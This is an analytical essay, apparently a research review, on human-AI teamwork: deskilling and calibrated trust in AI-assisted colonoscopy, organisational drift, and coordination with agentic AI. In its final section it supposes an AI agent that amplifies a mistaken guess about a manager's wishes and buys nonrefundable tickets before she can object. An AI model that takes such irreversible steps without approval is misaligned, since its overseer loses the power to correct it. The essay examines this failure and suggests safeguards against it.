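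Drift can affect the standard by which an organisation judges its machines. In the Polish centres, detection fell after AI was introduced, both on days with AI and on days without it. A centre that compared only these two kinds of day would conclude that AI had raised detection by 2.9 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials of AI in colonoscopy may have exaggerated its benefit in this way, because doctors in the comparison group had also grown used to AI. This explanation depends on AI having caused the decline they found, but keeping records from before a machine's introduction is a simple precaution.

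Much of the evidence for Rasmussen's account comes from accidents, and investigators who look for lost safety margins after an accident will usually find some. Many companies cut costs without having an accident, and some of the checks they remove are unnecessary, as Lawless would expect. A better test would be to record the safety margins of many similar companies and compare their accident rates over several years.

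Rasmussen doubted that safety campaigns could solve the problem, because the pressures return when a campaign ends. He recommended making the boundary visible and giving people a chance to practise working near it. A robotaxi company could do both by simulating a surge of requests every few months, to see whether its staff can handle fewer requests than before or the growing fleet is bringing them closer to their limit.

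### Learning to work together

People and machines can also do better together as people gain experience. In the Norwegian trial, the seven less experienced doctors found larger polyps in 31.9% of procedures before they had AI and in 39.5% while they used it. After the AI was removed, the rate was 36.3%, but it was about the same as at the start once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for which doctors had performed the procedures. Some of these doctors performed fewer than 30 procedures in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest lasting improvement.

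Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' unaided detection of adenomas did not decline after AI was introduced. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster, while the others did not change significantly. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, calls this a reassuring signal. But Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve over three years with or without AI.

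Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had learned colonoscopy with AI later got better results than conventionally trained doctors. Many critics of AI in training fear the opposite. However, the study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so differences in their ability could easily have affected the result.

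Users can also learn how far to trust a machine. A person has calibrated trust if she relies on the machine when it is likely to be right and overrules it when it is likely to be wrong. In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, people got better at this with practice because they saw the result of each decision. This learning requires prompt feedback and a machine whose mistakes follow a pattern. Feedback can be slow in medicine, where a doctor who misses an adenoma may not find out for years.

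Researchers can miss an improvement in calibration if they measure only how much people trust a machine. Suppose a machine gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones. At first its user accepts 810 of the right answers and 60 of the wrong ones. A few months later she accepts 855 and 30. Her overall acceptance rate has barely changed, from 87% to 88.5%, but she now accepts half as many wrong answers.

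Wang and colleagues found a shortage of long-term studies, so it is hard to say how often the benefits of experience outweigh the losses. They also criticise earlier frameworks for treating a team as a fixed arrangement of people and machines. A useful study would follow the same people for a year or more, separately record how they respond to the machine's right and wrong answers, and occasionally test them without the machine.

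### Shared situation awareness with agentic AI

Many researchers have assumed that a team stays coordinated because its members keep comparing what they know. In the standard theory, team members have shared situation awareness if their pictures of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next match well enough for them to work together. When one member's action surprises another, they talk, correct the mistake and improve their shared picture.

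Lou and colleagues argue that agentic AI, which plans and carries out long sequences of actions, weakens this assumption in three ways. It can change its plan while working, so a person's understanding may soon be out of date. It can give a fluent explanation with little evidence behind it. And its goals, rules and abilities can change between tasks. Human colleagues also change their plans, but shared norms and accountability limit how they do so.

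Under these conditions, the usual ways of staying coordinated might make things worse. Suppose a manager asks an AI agent to arrange a trip for 40 people. The agent infers from an early remark that she cares mainly about price, so it shows her only cheap hotels. She approves one, and the agent treats her approval as confirmation. With each exchange the agent becomes more confident in its guess, although she would have paid more for a hotel near the conference. Lou and colleagues warn that repeated updating may amplify a misunderstanding in this way.

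The manager could also understand everything and still lose control, which in the terms of the design account is observability without directability. Suppose the hotel turns out to be full, so the agent splits the group between two others, changes the flights to match and sends her an accurate summary. She and the agent now have the same information about the trip, but she can no longer object without losing money because the agent has already bought nonrefundable tickets.

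Lou and colleagues offer a commentary and a research agenda, without experiments of their own, so they show that these failures are possible but not how common they are. They also consider only one person working with one AI agent. A person who supervises several agents, or shares one with colleagues, has to keep their understanding of more teammates up to date.

The drone crews with a rigid synthetic pilot did not perform best, so forbidding an agent to change its plan would be a poor remedy. A designer could instead require the agent to ask before any step that is hard to reverse, and to report what has changed since the person last approved the plan. The agent could also state its guesses about what the person wants, so she can correct them. These measures all take some of her attention, and if the agent asked about every small step, she would soon start approving its requests without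 reading them.

Researchers could test the argument by letting people work with an agent for several weeks and regularly asking both to predict what will happen next. If the standard theory holds, their predictions should agree more often and become more accurate. If the two agree more while their predictions get worse, they are reinforcing each other's mistakes.
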